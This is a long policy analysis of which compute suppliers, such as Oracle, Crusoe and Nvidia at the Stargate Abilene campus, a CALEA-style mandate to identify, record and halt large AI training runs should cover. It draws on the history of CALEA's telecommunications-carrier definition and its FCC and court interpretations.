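# Which compute providers should an AI capability mandate cover?

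## What a capability mandate is and who supplies compute

A capability mandate is a law that requires companies to build a technical ability into their systems and maintain it so that the government can call on it later. The duty to have the ability is separate from the legal authority to use it. The familiar examples concern telephone networks. Some researchers now want related duties for companies that supply the computing power ("compute") used to train the most advanced AI systems. Training these systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can provide. Such a law would have to define which companies it covers.

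The American model is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA. The FBI had told Congress that digital telephone systems were making wiretaps harder to carry out, and CALEA made the telephone companies responsible for fixing that. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a telecommunications carrier (a term whose scope is disputed) must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications so that the government can intercept them. It must also be able to isolate call-identifying information, such as the number dialled, and deliver both off its premises, unobtrusively and without exposing other people's calls. The government may not dictate the design or use the capability without a court order or other lawful authorisation, and an employee of the carrier must take part in any interception on the carrier's premises. *The Communications Assistance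 for Law Enforcement Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) noted that industry, privacy groups and police agencies agreed that CALEA was meant to make sure carriers were ready once the police had obtained the power to conduct surveillance, not to expand that power.

Suppose Congress wrote a comparable law for compute, requiring covered providers to be able to identify large training runs on their equipment, keep records of them, and halt one when they receive a lawful order. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that compute providers could do roughly this kind of work by keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and in some cases restricting access. Their technical case is that providers could probably use the billing records and basic measurements of hardware use they already hold to tell training apart from inference (running a finished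 model to answer requests) and add up the compute each job consumed. Answering more detailed questions, such as what data went into the model, would require access to the customer's code. Heim and colleagues analysed feasibility but did not run a trial, and they count the evasion of workload classification among the problems still to solve.

The three abilities do not always sit with the same company. A landlord can cut the power to a hall full of chips without knowing what they are computing, and a company that bills by the chip-hour can produce good records without access to the building. Coverage should therefore depend on which ability the government wants, since a landlord could carry out a duty to halt but not a duty to identify. Cutting the power would also stop every tenant on the circuit, whereas CALEA requires a carrier to single out one subscriber and leave the rest alone. CALEA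 does offer a useful precedent for fitting a duty to what a company can see, because a carrier need not decrypt a customer's message unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

### Measuring a training run

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's output fits the training data. A frontier training run produces a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Heim and colleagues take this definition from the British government. A regulator cannot apply it in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until the run is over, so laws and analysts tend to use the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability.

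The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure how fast the hardware does it. A cluster is a set of chips networked closely enough to work on one run together. Its speed multiplied by the running time gives the run's total FLOP.

As of July 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch can estimate only models that their developers have announced and about which enough is public. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs now under way may use far more compute than Grok 4's did.

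Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the chips at a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. At that speed, 5 × 10²⁶ operations take a little under three days. A real run would take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed, and because Epoch's figure counts 8-bit operations, which chips perform faster than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the 16-bit speed is half as high and the run reaches a third of it, the run would take about seventeen days.

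However, a large data center does not always host large training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Someone who saw only the site's electricity use would struggle to tell whether it was doing those 23 runs, doing one much larger run, or answering customers' questions.

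### The layers of supply

Heim and colleagues use "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing resources available for developing or deploying AI, including companies that use their chips only in-house. They prefer the term to "cloud", which refers to a business model. There are up to six roles between the chip factory and the finished model, and one company can fill several of them.

The chipmaker designs the chips and chooses who buys them. It knows how many each buyer ordered, but it ordinarily cannot see what the chips compute after delivery.

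The chip owner decides who may use the chips and on what terms. It can observe more about their use if it also runs the machines. A leasing company that only holds title sees just the contract and the payments.

The building operator controls space, cooling, physical access and electricity. It can measure and cut the power to each hall, but it cannot see the software.

The cloud operator runs the machines and allocates them to customers over a network. It knows how many chips each account is using and for how long, can usually see how hard the chips are working, and can suspend one customer without interrupting the others. Most of what Heim and colleagues propose depends on the operator having this information and control.

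A reseller buys capacity from a cloud operator and sells it on. The reseller controls the contract with the final customer and knows who that customer is, but the operator may know only the reseller.

The developer writes the training code, holds the data and the resulting model, knows exactly what a run is for, and can stop it at any moment. One could therefore object that the duty should fall on the developer alone. Heim and colleagues answer that governments already rely heavily on what AI companies report about themselves, and that those companies have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing. The government can use a supplier's records to check the developer's account. Heim and colleagues also say that duties on providers should complement the regulation of developers, not replace it.

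### The Abilene campus

The Abilene site is part of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres for OpenAI. Public sources (company announcements, trade reporting and Epoch's estimates) are enough to identify who fills nearly every role.

Lancium owns the land for the Stargate campus in Abilene, and Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, is developing the campus, according to Data Center Dynamics in *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Crusoe (2025) announced that it would sponsor the eight buildings in a $15 billion joint venture with Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment platform, and funds managed by the asset manager Blue Owl. For the first phase, Kirkland & Ellis, in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), described a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase and a long-term lease of the entire project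 to a single unnamed hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies. The tenant is Oracle. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Stargate secures 11.6 billion dollars for mega data center*, reported that Oracle would lease the site for 15 years and that Crusoe would operate it. Saxena (2026), in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*, reported that Crusoe built a 300-megawatt gas plant there and powers the campus from both that plant and the grid.

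Oracle supplies the computers at OpenAI's Texas site. *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, published by The Decoder and citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Oracle would buy the chips from Nvidia and rent the computing power to OpenAI. According to Data Center Dynamics, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the machine. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user. Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch estimates that the last two were working by 1 November, which would bring the site to the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

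The table compares these companies against the assumed duty. Its last three columns are inferences from what each company controls and have not been tested on site.

| Role | At Abilene | Identify a run | Keep records of it | Halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner and outside investors | Lancium; Blue Owl, Primary Digital | No | Leases and finance only | Not directly |
| Chipmaker | Nvidia | No | Sales only | No |
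| Building operator | Crusoe | No | Electricity use only | Yes, by cutting power |
| Chip owner and cloud operator | Oracle | Probably | Yes | Yes, for one customer or one set of machines |
| Reseller | None reported | – | – | – |
| Developer | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Oracle is the only supplier here that could plausibly carry out the whole duty. A law that named "data centre owners" would cover the joint venture instead, which could turn the machines off but could not tell which were being used for training. Naming Stargate would do no better, because according to The Decoder's account of the chip purchase, the Stargate venture is not financially involved in the site.

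Sorting companies by type would not work either, because the same firm plays different roles at different sites. Crusoe is a landlord at Abilene but also sells its own cloud computing. On the land next door it is working with another tenant, Microsoft. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) records that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there and that Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe for a 900-megawatt site. A definition based on a company's role at each cluster would handle this better than a list of company names.

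Any one provider also has only a partial view of a developer's compute use. In 2026 OpenAI rented its capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Oracle's records could show a run at Abilene but not what OpenAI was doing on Microsoft's or CoreWeave's machines. For much the same reason, Epoch added a tracker of who uses AI chips to its existing tracker of who owns them (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

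At Abilene, "cluster" could mean a single building or the whole campus. Crusoe's announcement described up to 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips per building on a single network, while Epoch describes the campus as the expected home of OpenAI's largest cluster. If each building were its own cluster, the three-day calculation above would become 23 days. Whether a site crosses a size threshold could depend on which meaning is used.

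### Two ways for a definition to fail

The first failure is to leave out training that matters. A law that covered only companies selling compute to outside customers would reach Oracle at Abilene, but it would miss a developer that bought the same chips and ran them in its own building. Heim and colleagues insist that an AI company should not escape by labelling its use "internal". Even a gap that covers little training at first can grow, because developers can move their training to whatever the law leaves out. Heim and colleagues also worry that developers could move to countries with lighter oversight.

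The opposite mistake is to define providers so widely that the mandate burdens every small company that rents out chips, even though very few runs are at issue. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch's extrapolation gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Heim and colleagues therefore want to limit the duties to providers that can support large-scale AI work, and to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

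Each of them would have to pay for the capability even if it never received an order. CALEA originally gave carriers until October 1998 to modify their equipment, but the deadline slipped to June 2002 after long disputes over technical standards, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law allowed the government to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by the start of 1995, and left them to pay for anything newer. Under similar terms, a small cloud company would have to buy or build monitoring tools for training runs that its chips could not host.

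## How CALEA defines a telecommunications carrier

The first proposals for a wiretap-readiness law would have applied to every provider of electronic communications services, "which meant every business and institution in the country", according to *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the CALEA bill. The committee called that approach impractical and said that no law enforcement need justified it. It limited the requirement to telecommunications common carriers, the companies on which the police had always served most of their wiretap orders.

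The committee also had some evidence about where wiretaps were failing, because the FBI had given Congress details of 183 cases in which police ran into technical problems. The largest group, 54 cases, involved cellular systems that could not handle enough wiretaps at once. The other categories in the committee's summary also concerned telephone services or features, such as call forwarding and voice mail. The FBI wanted the law, and outsiders could not check its count because Congress agreed not to publish the details. However, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had separately found that new technologies were obstructing wiretaps, and the telephone industry's chief spokesman conceded that new services would probably make some wiretaps impossible.

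### The wording

Part (A) of the definition in section 1001(8) of Title 47 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2020) covers any person or entity that transmits or switches wire or electronic communications as a "common carrier for hire". Transmission means carrying a signal from one place to another, and switching means connecting it to the right recipient. A common carrier for hire is a business that offers to carry things for the general public in return for payment. The House committee expected this part to cover local and long-distance telephone companies, satellite and cable operators, and electric utilities that sold telecommunications services to the public.

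In the committee's draft, "common carrier" had the same meaning as in the Communications Act of 1934, the main federal telephone law. Congress left that cross-reference out of the final text. In 1996 it overhauled the Communications Act, which raised the question of whether CALEA's definition had changed too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and writes rules under CALEA, decided in *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1999) that it had not, because the 1996 law neither repealed nor mentioned CALEA's definitions and expressly ruled out changing existing law by implication. The FCC expected the two laws to give the same answer in virtually every case, but it would apply CALEA's definition independently. Five years later it tentatively concluded that Congress had meant CALEA's definition to be more inclusive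 than the Communications Act's.

Part (B) adds two groups. The first is companies that provide commercial mobile service, which CALEA defines by reference to the Communications Act. The service must be run for profit, offer interconnection (users can reach the public telephone network), and be offered to the public or to classes of users broad enough to make it "effectively available to a substantial portion of the public". The second group is companies whose service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, if the FCC also finds that covering them is in the public interest. This substantial-replacement test became the basis of an FCC order in 2005 and a court ruling in 2006.

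Part (C) excludes persons or entities "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", and any class of carriers that the FCC exempts by rule after consulting the Attorney General. Congress added this exemption power late, since the committee's draft did not include it. The FCC must make two findings to cover a company under the replacement clause, but it need only consult the Attorney General to exempt a class of carriers, and the definition sets no test for that decision.

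### Coverage by service

A company that meets the definition owes the capability duty only for equipment, facilities or services that let a customer "originate, terminate, or direct communications", according to the text of the duty quoted in the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999). The FCC read this limit together with the definition and concluded that a company is a carrier only "to the extent" that it offers such services.

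If a cable operator sells telephone service over its cable, CALEA applies to the telephone service but not to the television channels on the same cable, because television is not a telecommunications service. Similarly, if an electric utility sells telephone service, CALEA applies to that service but not to the utility's electricity business.

The House committee distinguished between carrying e-mail and storing it. The company that carries a customer's message to the e-mail provider must be able to intercept it on the way, but the company that stores the message in a mailbox has no such duty. The committee treated voice mail the same way, covering the redirection of a call to the mailbox but not the storage of the recording. A telephone company that ran its own e-mail service would therefore have to build in interception for messages in transit but not for messages in storage.

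The committee excluded internet service providers and thought police would lose little by this. It expected police to intercept internet traffic, like other communications, at the carrier that connected the customer to the public telephone network. That made sense in 1994, when most people reached the internet by telephone. The law later covered some of these providers. The Congressional Research Service reported that the FCC gave broadband providers with their own facilities, and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, until 14 May 2007 to comply.

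### The two exclusions

Section 1001(6) of the U.S. Code defines an information service as offering the ability to create, obtain, store, convert, process, retrieve, use or supply information over a telecommunications link. Those verbs would also describe much of what a cloud computing company does. The committee's draft named electronic publishing and electronic messaging as examples, and Congress added services that let customers store information and retrieve it later. To let the term keep up with software, the committee named Lotus Notes and Microsoft Exchange, two office messaging products of the time, and said that it meant to include whatever developed from them. Congress excluded the systems a carrier uses to manage its own network. Without that exclusion, a telephone company could have argued that the computers running its switches were processing information.

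The private-network exclusion is in section 1002(b)(2), which limits the capability duty but does not change who counts as a carrier. In the text Justia reproduces, the duty does not apply to equipment, facilities or services that help to carry or switch communications for private networks, or that serve only to connect carriers with one another. The section also repeats the exclusion of information services.

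The committee's main examples of private networks were those used for cash machines, card payments, bank transfers and stock exchange trading. It excluded them even when the bank rented its lines from a telephone company. The committee said these networks had not caused problems for the police, who seldom tapped them and could already get the financial records under banking law, and that there were good security reasons to keep them closed.

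The committee acknowledged a drawback to excluding office switchboards, known as private branch exchanges (PBXs). A PBX routes calls inside an organisation and shares a few outside lines among its staff, so a telephone company that taps one of those lines may be unable to separate the suspect's calls from those of colleagues. The committee excluded PBXs anyway and urged courts to examine requests to tap such lines very carefully.

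The committee listed long-distance companies as examples of telecommunications carriers, but it also gave long-distance carriage as an example of a service that need not meet any wiretap standard. Because of the exclusion for links between carriers, a company that only passes a call from one carrier to another has no wiretap obligations for that part of its network. Police can still intercept the call through the carrier at either end.

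Neither exclusion exempts anyone from helping with a court-ordered wiretap. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not require a telephone company to help with a wiretap, and two months later Congress changed the law. Since then, a court issuing a wiretap order has been able to direct a communications provider, landlord, custodian or other person to give the necessary technical help. Before CALEA, no court had decided whether companies also had to design their systems so that wiretaps would work. CALEA imposed that duty on carriers alone. Congress could define carriers narrowly partly because the broader duty to help with wiretaps already existed.

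### The hard cases of 1999

The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1997), a notice of proposed rules, asked for comments on which classes of carrier the definition should include. It estimated that about 3,500 businesses would have to keep records under the proposed rules. The FCC answered the questions about the definition in its 1999 order.

Commenters disagreed about whether the definition should include telephone resellers, which resell service they buy from a carrier. RCR Wireless reported in *CALEA Deadline Should Be Rolled Back, Commenters Tell FCC* that the Personal Communications Industry Association wanted to include resellers insofar as they alone held customer information that police needed. The association said courts had traditionally treated resellers as common carriers, but it warned the FCC not to make them "do the impossible" by answering for another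 company's network. Motorola opposed including resellers for technical reasons and noted that a 1968 law already required them to work with the police.

The FCC settled on a position close to the association's. Resellers are generally subject to CALEA, but they are responsible only for their own facilities, and the underlying carrier is responsible for the rest. The statute supports this reading, since it requires a carrier to make "its equipment, facilities, or services" capable of interception. But if CALEA does not apply to the underlying carrier, nobody has a duty to make the network that carries the reseller's calls capable of interception.

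The FCC excluded pay telephone operators from the definition, although they sell calls to the public. It relied partly on the House committee's remark that the duty was for the parts of the public network where police served most of their surveillance orders. It also reasoned that pay telephone operators lack the information and the means to carry out a wiretap, which remain with the carrier that supplies the line. That reason is hard to reconcile with the FCC's treatment of resellers, which may also depend on another company's switches. The difference may be that a reseller can have its own facilities and usually knows who its customers are, while a pay telephone operator serves strangers. The FCC's published summary does not compare the two.

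The order also excluded most PBX providers and many "aggregators" (businesses, such as hotels, that make telephones available to people on their premises). The FCC reasoned that their offerings are confined to what are essentially private networks.

The FCC then ruled that CALEA applies to joint-use facilities, which provide both a telecommunications service and an information service, because otherwise police could lose the ability to tap the telecommunications service. Its example was DSL, which sends data over a telephone line. Customers often used DSL to reach information services, but telephone companies generally offered it as a telecommunications service, so CALEA applied. CALEA would not cover a separate system that a carrier built solely for information services, or a company that used its own satellites only to distribute information. A company can therefore keep an information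 service outside CALEA by physically separating it from its telephone business, though it has to pay to run two systems.

The FCC had to treat mobile radio in more detail because many businesses ran radio systems that only partly resembled telephone networks. CALEA does not cover a private mobile radio operator, such as one serving a company's own fleet of vehicles. If that operator uses its facilities to sell interconnected service for profit to the public or a substantial portion of it, CALEA covers that service. The FCC applied the same reasoning to push-to-talk dispatch, in which a user presses a button to speak to a group. CALEA covers dispatch only when it is offered with interconnected service, because it then does the same job as speed dialling and conference calling.

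According to RCR Wireless, the American Mobile Telecommunications Association had asked the FCC to exempt private mobile radio permanently. It argued that most specialised radio systems could not isolate one user as police required, and that when a system had few telephone connections, police could tap a suspect more efficiently at the local telephone company's switch. The FCC recognised that compliance might be burdensome or even impossible for some commercial operators, but it declined to exempt whole classes of them without more evidence about the effects on operators and on CALEA's aims.

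Another part of the law covers hardship. A carrier can ask for more time or petition the FCC to rule that compliance is not "reasonably achievable" for a particular piece of equipment or service installed after 1 January 1995. The FCC must then weigh factors including public safety, privacy, household telephone rates and the carrier's finances. It said it would count only the added cost of compliance and expect detailed figures. It also said a solution forcing a carrier to change vendors and buy costly new switches would generally not be reasonably achievable.

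The definition sets no minimum size, so a carrier's size matters only at this later petition stage, where the FCC said it might be significant. This makes it harder for a company to avoid coverage by staying small, but a small company has to pay for its petition and may lose.

### The FBI's objection and the missing list

RCR Wireless reported that the FCC had proposed in 1997 to describe a carrier as an entity that "holds itself out to serve the public indiscriminately". The Telecommunications Industry Association thought this wording went beyond what Congress had intended. The FBI's main worry was that it would cover too little, because a company could hold itself out as serving only particular groups, on purpose or by accident, and criminals could then move to it.

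In 1999 the FCC replied that the FBI had misread "indiscriminately." Courts had long used the word to describe common carriers, and it meant only that a company offered its services to the general public. A company did not have to accept every applicant to count as a common carrier, so a telephone company cannot escape that status by turning a few people away and claiming to be private. The FCC's reading is less effective against a company that really does sell only to a closed group. For mobile services, the phrase about a substantial portion of the public covers some of those companies. Part (A) has no similar phrase for services over wires, so only the replacement clause, which does not contain the words "common carrier," could cover wireline companies that sell to a closed group.

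The FCC also declined to put a list of covered companies into its rules. In 1997 it had proposed copying the statutory definition into them, but by 1999 it had decided that the statute and its legislative history were clear enough to apply case by case. It worried that people would treat a list of examples as complete. A company missing from the list could then claim to be exempt, and a new kind of service would fall outside the law until the FCC amended its rules. The FCC saw no need at that point to use its powers to add or exempt classes of companies. As a result, each company has to work out for itself whether a service falls under CALEA, and may learn that it was wrong only after it has built the service.

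### Four questions about a service

To apply the definition, a regulator has to answer four questions about each service a company offers.

**What does the service do?** It must transmit or switch communications for a customer. This requirement separates a telephone call from a television programme, and sending an e-mail from storing it. Changes in technology are most likely to affect the answer to this question, because the same equipment can do both jobs.

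A carrier must offer its service to the public or, for mobile services, to a substantial portion of the public. An office switchboard does not meet this requirement, even though it does the same thing as a telephone company's switch.

CALEA's definition requires a carrier to operate for hire. Payment alone did not decide any of the hard cases in 1999, because nearly every company that carried the public's calls charged for it. The requirement would matter far more in a market where large users commonly supply themselves, as some AI developers do with computing power.

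Whose facilities a company uses matters under CALEA, although section 1001(8) doesn't mention ownership. It matters because the capability duty covers only a carrier's own equipment, facilities or services, and because of how the FCC treats resellers. A reseller is a carrier whether or not it uses its own facilities, but how much it must do depends on whose facilities they are. Pay telephone operators fall outside the definition partly because they depend on another company's equipment.

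## The substantial-replacement test

CALEA's replacement clause lets the FCC impose the wiretap-readiness duty on a company that is neither a common carrier nor a mobile operator. Congress enacted the clause in October 1994. In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to declare that CALEA already covered broadband internet access and internet telephony. The FCC did not use the clause until August 2005.

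The FCC declined to rule on the petition alone and asked for comments in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2004). It noted there that it had never asked the public what the parts of the clause meant. Its final order (2005), which has the same title, brought both services under CALEA. The compliance deadline of May 2007 came more than twelve years after Congress passed the law.

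### The three findings

The FCC can cover a company under this clause only if it finds that the company provides a switching or transmission service, that the service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service, and that covering the company is in the public interest. The company then becomes a carrier only to the extent that it provides that service.

Commenters disagreed about what counts as switching. When Congress passed CALEA in 1994, a telephone switch usually set up a circuit, a path that stayed open between two callers until one hung up. Internet equipment divides a message into packets and forwards each one separately. Some commenters argued that Congress meant only circuit switching. The FCC disagreed, and counted routers and softswitches (software that does the job of a telephone switch) because they also direct communications to their destinations. It reasoned that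 the narrower meaning would prevent it from ever applying the clause to advanced digital services, even though CALEA was meant to deal with such technology.

The FCC read "transmission" broadly too. Under the Communications Act, telecommunications means carrying information without changing its form or content. CALEA has no such condition, so a company that converts a message into another format on the way is still transmitting it.

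CALEA does not define the public interest. The FCC decided to rely mainly on the factors the House committee had directed it to consider, which were whether coverage would promote competition, encourage new technologies, and protect public safety and national security. It gave no formula for weighing them. In 2004 it suggested that these factors might favour leaving out some companies, such as small firms selling wireless broadband in rural areas, if the police could get what they needed by other means.

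### What counts as a substantial portion

The phrase "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" can mean a large share of all the local telephone service people use, in which case the FCC would have to count customers. It can also mean a large part of what telephone service does for one customer, in which case the FCC would have to look at functions.

A coalition of internet service providers and Net2Phone, an internet telephony company, argued for a demanding version of the customer-counting reading. According to the FCC, they said a service had to replace every aspect of traditional local service in a particular state, not just some functions for certain individuals. Verizon argued that the phrase made sense only in functional terms.

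The FCC sided with Verizon. In 2004 it proposed that replacing *any* portion of what a telephone line did for an individual subscriber would be enough. The final order is a little stricter. The FCC acknowledged that "substantial" must mean something and required the service to replace a significant function, but it still refused to require widespread use.

EarthLink, an internet provider, wanted the FCC to read "substantial portion" as it had in the Communications Act's definition of commercial mobile service. The FCC replied that a term can have different meanings in the two laws, and that the wording also differs. The mobile definition refers to "a substantial portion of the public", which suggests counting people, while CALEA's replacement clause refers to "a substantial portion" of the telephone service. The legislative history gives EarthLink some support, however. The FCC conceded that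 Congress had used "substantial portion of the public" when it discussed the replacement clause, and that the House committee's report contained the words "within a state", which suggest a market of some size.

Suppose a state has a million telephone customers, and 10,000 of them (1 per cent) replace their telephone lines with a new internet calling service. If the FCC had to judge substantial replacement by counting customers, 1 per cent would almost certainly not be enough. The company would have no duty under the clause until many more people had switched. A court could order it to help with a wiretap, but the company would not have had to build the means to do so in advance.

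Under the FCC's reading, the new service would already satisfy the replacement finding. Each of the 10,000 customers now makes and receives calls through it, so it does nearly everything their telephone line did. The result would be the same with 100 customers, but a service with 600,000 customers that replaced only one minor calling feature would fail. The number of customers could still matter to the public interest finding, but only as one consideration among several.

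The functional reading suits a wiretap law, because police tap one subscriber at a time and a suspect may be among the 1 per cent. The FCC also had a practical reason to act before a new technology was in wide use, since adding wiretap features to existing networks would be much harder and more expensive than designing them in. But a young company with few customers then has to pay for the capability before it knows whether its service will succeed.

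### Broadband

The order covers every "facilities-based" provider of broadband internet access, which roughly means a company that connects customers over its own network, whether that network uses telephone wires, cable, satellite, radio or power lines.

The switching or transmission finding was easy, because no commenter denied that these companies carry data. The replacement finding was harder to justify, because a household could buy broadband and keep its telephone. The FCC answered that in 1994 people used the local telephone network both to make local calls and to reach other services, including long-distance carriers and the internet. A home computer got online by making a telephone call. Broadband replaced this use of the telephone network for internet access, and the FCC treated that function as a substantial portion of the old service.

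On the public interest, the FCC said that covering all facilities-based providers would not distort competition and would stop criminals from moving to less regulated networks. It did not expect coverage to hold back new technology, because broadband companies already had to cooperate with surveillance orders and had built more broadband in the year since the FCC first proposed to cover them. That growth is weak evidence, because no company had yet had to comply. The FCC gave the most weight to public safety, saying it could not be in the public interest for terrorists and criminals to escape surveillance by replacing dial-up with broadband.

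The FCC could make this finding without proof that wiretaps were failing. Law enforcement agencies had told it that providers without CALEA features were compromising their surveillance. Opponents disputed this in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2006), which asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case. They said that no agency had identified any obstacle to intercepting internet communications, and that every attempted interception in the court record had succeeded. This is one side's account, but it contrasts sharply with 1994, when the FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases.

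The FCC left out places that buy broadband for their visitors to use, such as the schools, libraries, hotels and coffee shops it had given as examples in 2004. A café that offers its customers internet access has no CALEA duty, but the company that supplies the café's connection does. This spares a very large number of small businesses, though the supplier may not be able to tell one café customer from another, much as a telephone company may struggle to separate calls from an office switchboard. The FCC also left out home gateways and cordless phones, which it compared to private networks.

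The FCC still had to deal with the information-services exclusion, because it had classified broadband as an information service under the Communications Act. It decided that under CALEA it could separate a service into parts. The duty applies to the part that switches and transmits, but not to e-mail storage, web hosting or the lookup of internet addresses. The FCC acknowledged that this could be seen as a departure from its 1999 order, in which it had said that merely using transmission facilities to distribute an information service did not bring a company under CALEA. It explained that it had not considered the replacement clause then.

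### Internet telephony

In 2004 the FCC proposed to apply CALEA to "managed" internet telephony but not to "non-managed" services. In a managed service, the company handles the calls and lets customers reach any telephone subscriber. In a non-managed service, users connect directly with one another, and the company may do little more than provide a directory of their internet addresses.

The law enforcement agencies had suggested a different approach based on three business models, which differed in how the telephony company was related to the broadband company. The FCC rejected this because companies could design their services to fall outside the models.

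The final order dropped the managed distinction as well. The comments had convinced the FCC that nobody could administer it, and the Justice Department was open to another approach. The FCC instead covered "interconnected" services, which carry two-way voice calls in real time, need a broadband connection and compatible equipment at the customer's end, and let users receive calls from and make calls to the public telephone network. Once a service qualifies, the duty covers all its calls, including those between two of its own users that never reach the telephone network.

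Interconnection is easier to check than management, because anyone can test whether a service can reach an ordinary telephone. But it also lets companies avoid coverage, because a service that connects only its own users falls outside the wording, however many users it has. Read literally, the wording also excludes a service that can call ordinary telephones but cannot receive calls from them. The FCC opened a further rulemaking, also in 2005 and under the same title, to explore whether CALEA should apply to telephony services that are not interconnected.

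The three findings were simpler to apply to interconnected services than to broadband. The providers use routers or other servers to direct calls, so they provide switching even if they own no transmission lines. Customers can do nearly everything with the service that they could do with an ordinary telephone, so it replaces the calling function. The FCC made much the same public-interest points about competition and technology as it had for broadband, and added that telephony providers were already developing CALEA capabilities.

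Some commenters argued that covering the telephony companies was unnecessary because police could intercept the calls on the public telephone network or on the networks that carry the data. The FCC replied that a broadband company is unlikely to have some of the information police need, such as whether a suspect has forwarded a call, added someone to a conference call, or used a speed-dial entry. The telephony company would have it. The FCC concluded that both companies must be covered, even when they serve the same customer on the same call.

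The law enforcement agencies also wanted to avoid another long delay when the next technology arrived. They proposed that the FCC presume a service was covered if it competed directly with a covered one, and that any company that believed it was exempt should have to ask the FCC. In 2004 the FCC tentatively rejected this proposal. It thought Congress had not meant companies to need clearance before launching a service, and it feared that such a requirement would discourage them from developing new ones. Under that approach, a provider whose service could be covered only under the replacement clause has no duty until the FCC makes the three findings about that service.

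### The court challenge

The American Council on Education, which represents about 1,800 colleges and related organisations, challenged the order alongside library associations, civil liberties groups and technology companies. In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order by two votes to one.

The challengers relied mainly on *Brand X*, a Supreme Court decision from the year before. The Court had upheld the FCC's view that cable broadband was entirely an information service under the Communications Act. CALEA defines information services in nearly the same words, so the challengers argued that broadband must fall within CALEA's exclusion.

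Judge Sentelle, writing for the majority, applied *Chevron* deference. Under this doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, a court enforced a statute's clear meaning, but if the statute was ambiguous it accepted any reasonable reading by the agency in charge. The majority reasoned that *Brand X* had only accepted one reasonable reading of a different law, without settling what broadband is. That law was meant to deregulate the industry, whereas CALEA is a law-enforcement statute.

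The majority also found differences in the two statutes' wording. The Communications Act has no replacement clause. CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that a single service can be partly covered and partly excluded. The majority said it could not reject the FCC's reasonable reading in favor of "an alternatively plausible (or an even better) one".

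Judge Edwards dissented, pointing out that CALEA defines information services as ones offered "via telecommunications", so telecommunications is part of every excluded service. If the FCC can separate that part and regulate it, the exclusion covers nothing. The FCC had given e-mail storage as an example of what remained excluded, but Edwards replied that storage considered apart from transmission is no longer offered "via telecommunications", so it would not meet the definition either. He thought the FCC might be right that covering broadband would serve police better, but that only Congress could make that change.

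Edwards, in dissent, accepted that the FCC could have used the clause to cover internet telephony. On this point he too used the functional reading. He had no doubt that internet telephony replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, because it did the same things for the customer.

The Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar argument by analogy in its petition. If the fruit at lunch must be apples, and may include other fruit that the agency chooses, but cannot include oranges, the agency may add pears but not oranges. The FCC had said the replacement clause would have no significance unless it reached some services that the Communications Act treats as information services. The Center answered that the clause could cover companies that carry communications without being common carriers, such as some satellite and wireless businesses. It also objected that neither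 the FCC nor the majority had addressed CALEA's other exclusion of information services, in the section that sets out the capability duty.

The challengers also had support in the 1994 hearings. The American Council on Education's *Brief for Petitioners* (2006) quoted Louis Freeh, then FBI director, agreeing that the bill was designed to leave out the internet. The FCC's strongest reply is that Congress excluded internet companies when police could still tap the telephone line that led to them. Broadband companies provided both the line and the internet service. If the exclusion covered everything they did, police would lose access to a connection that CALEA had covered under dial-up. A judge who gives most weight to the exclusion's wording will probably side with Edwards, while one who gives more weight to what Congress expected police to be able to tap will find the FCC's reading easier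 to accept.

### University networks

The colleges were mainly worried about their own campus networks. In a footnote to the order, the FCC said that a network appeared to be private, and so outside CALEA, if it connected an institution's members to one another or to shared libraries of data and was closed to the general public. But if a private network connects to the internet or the public telephone network, CALEA covers whoever provides the facilities that "support the connection".

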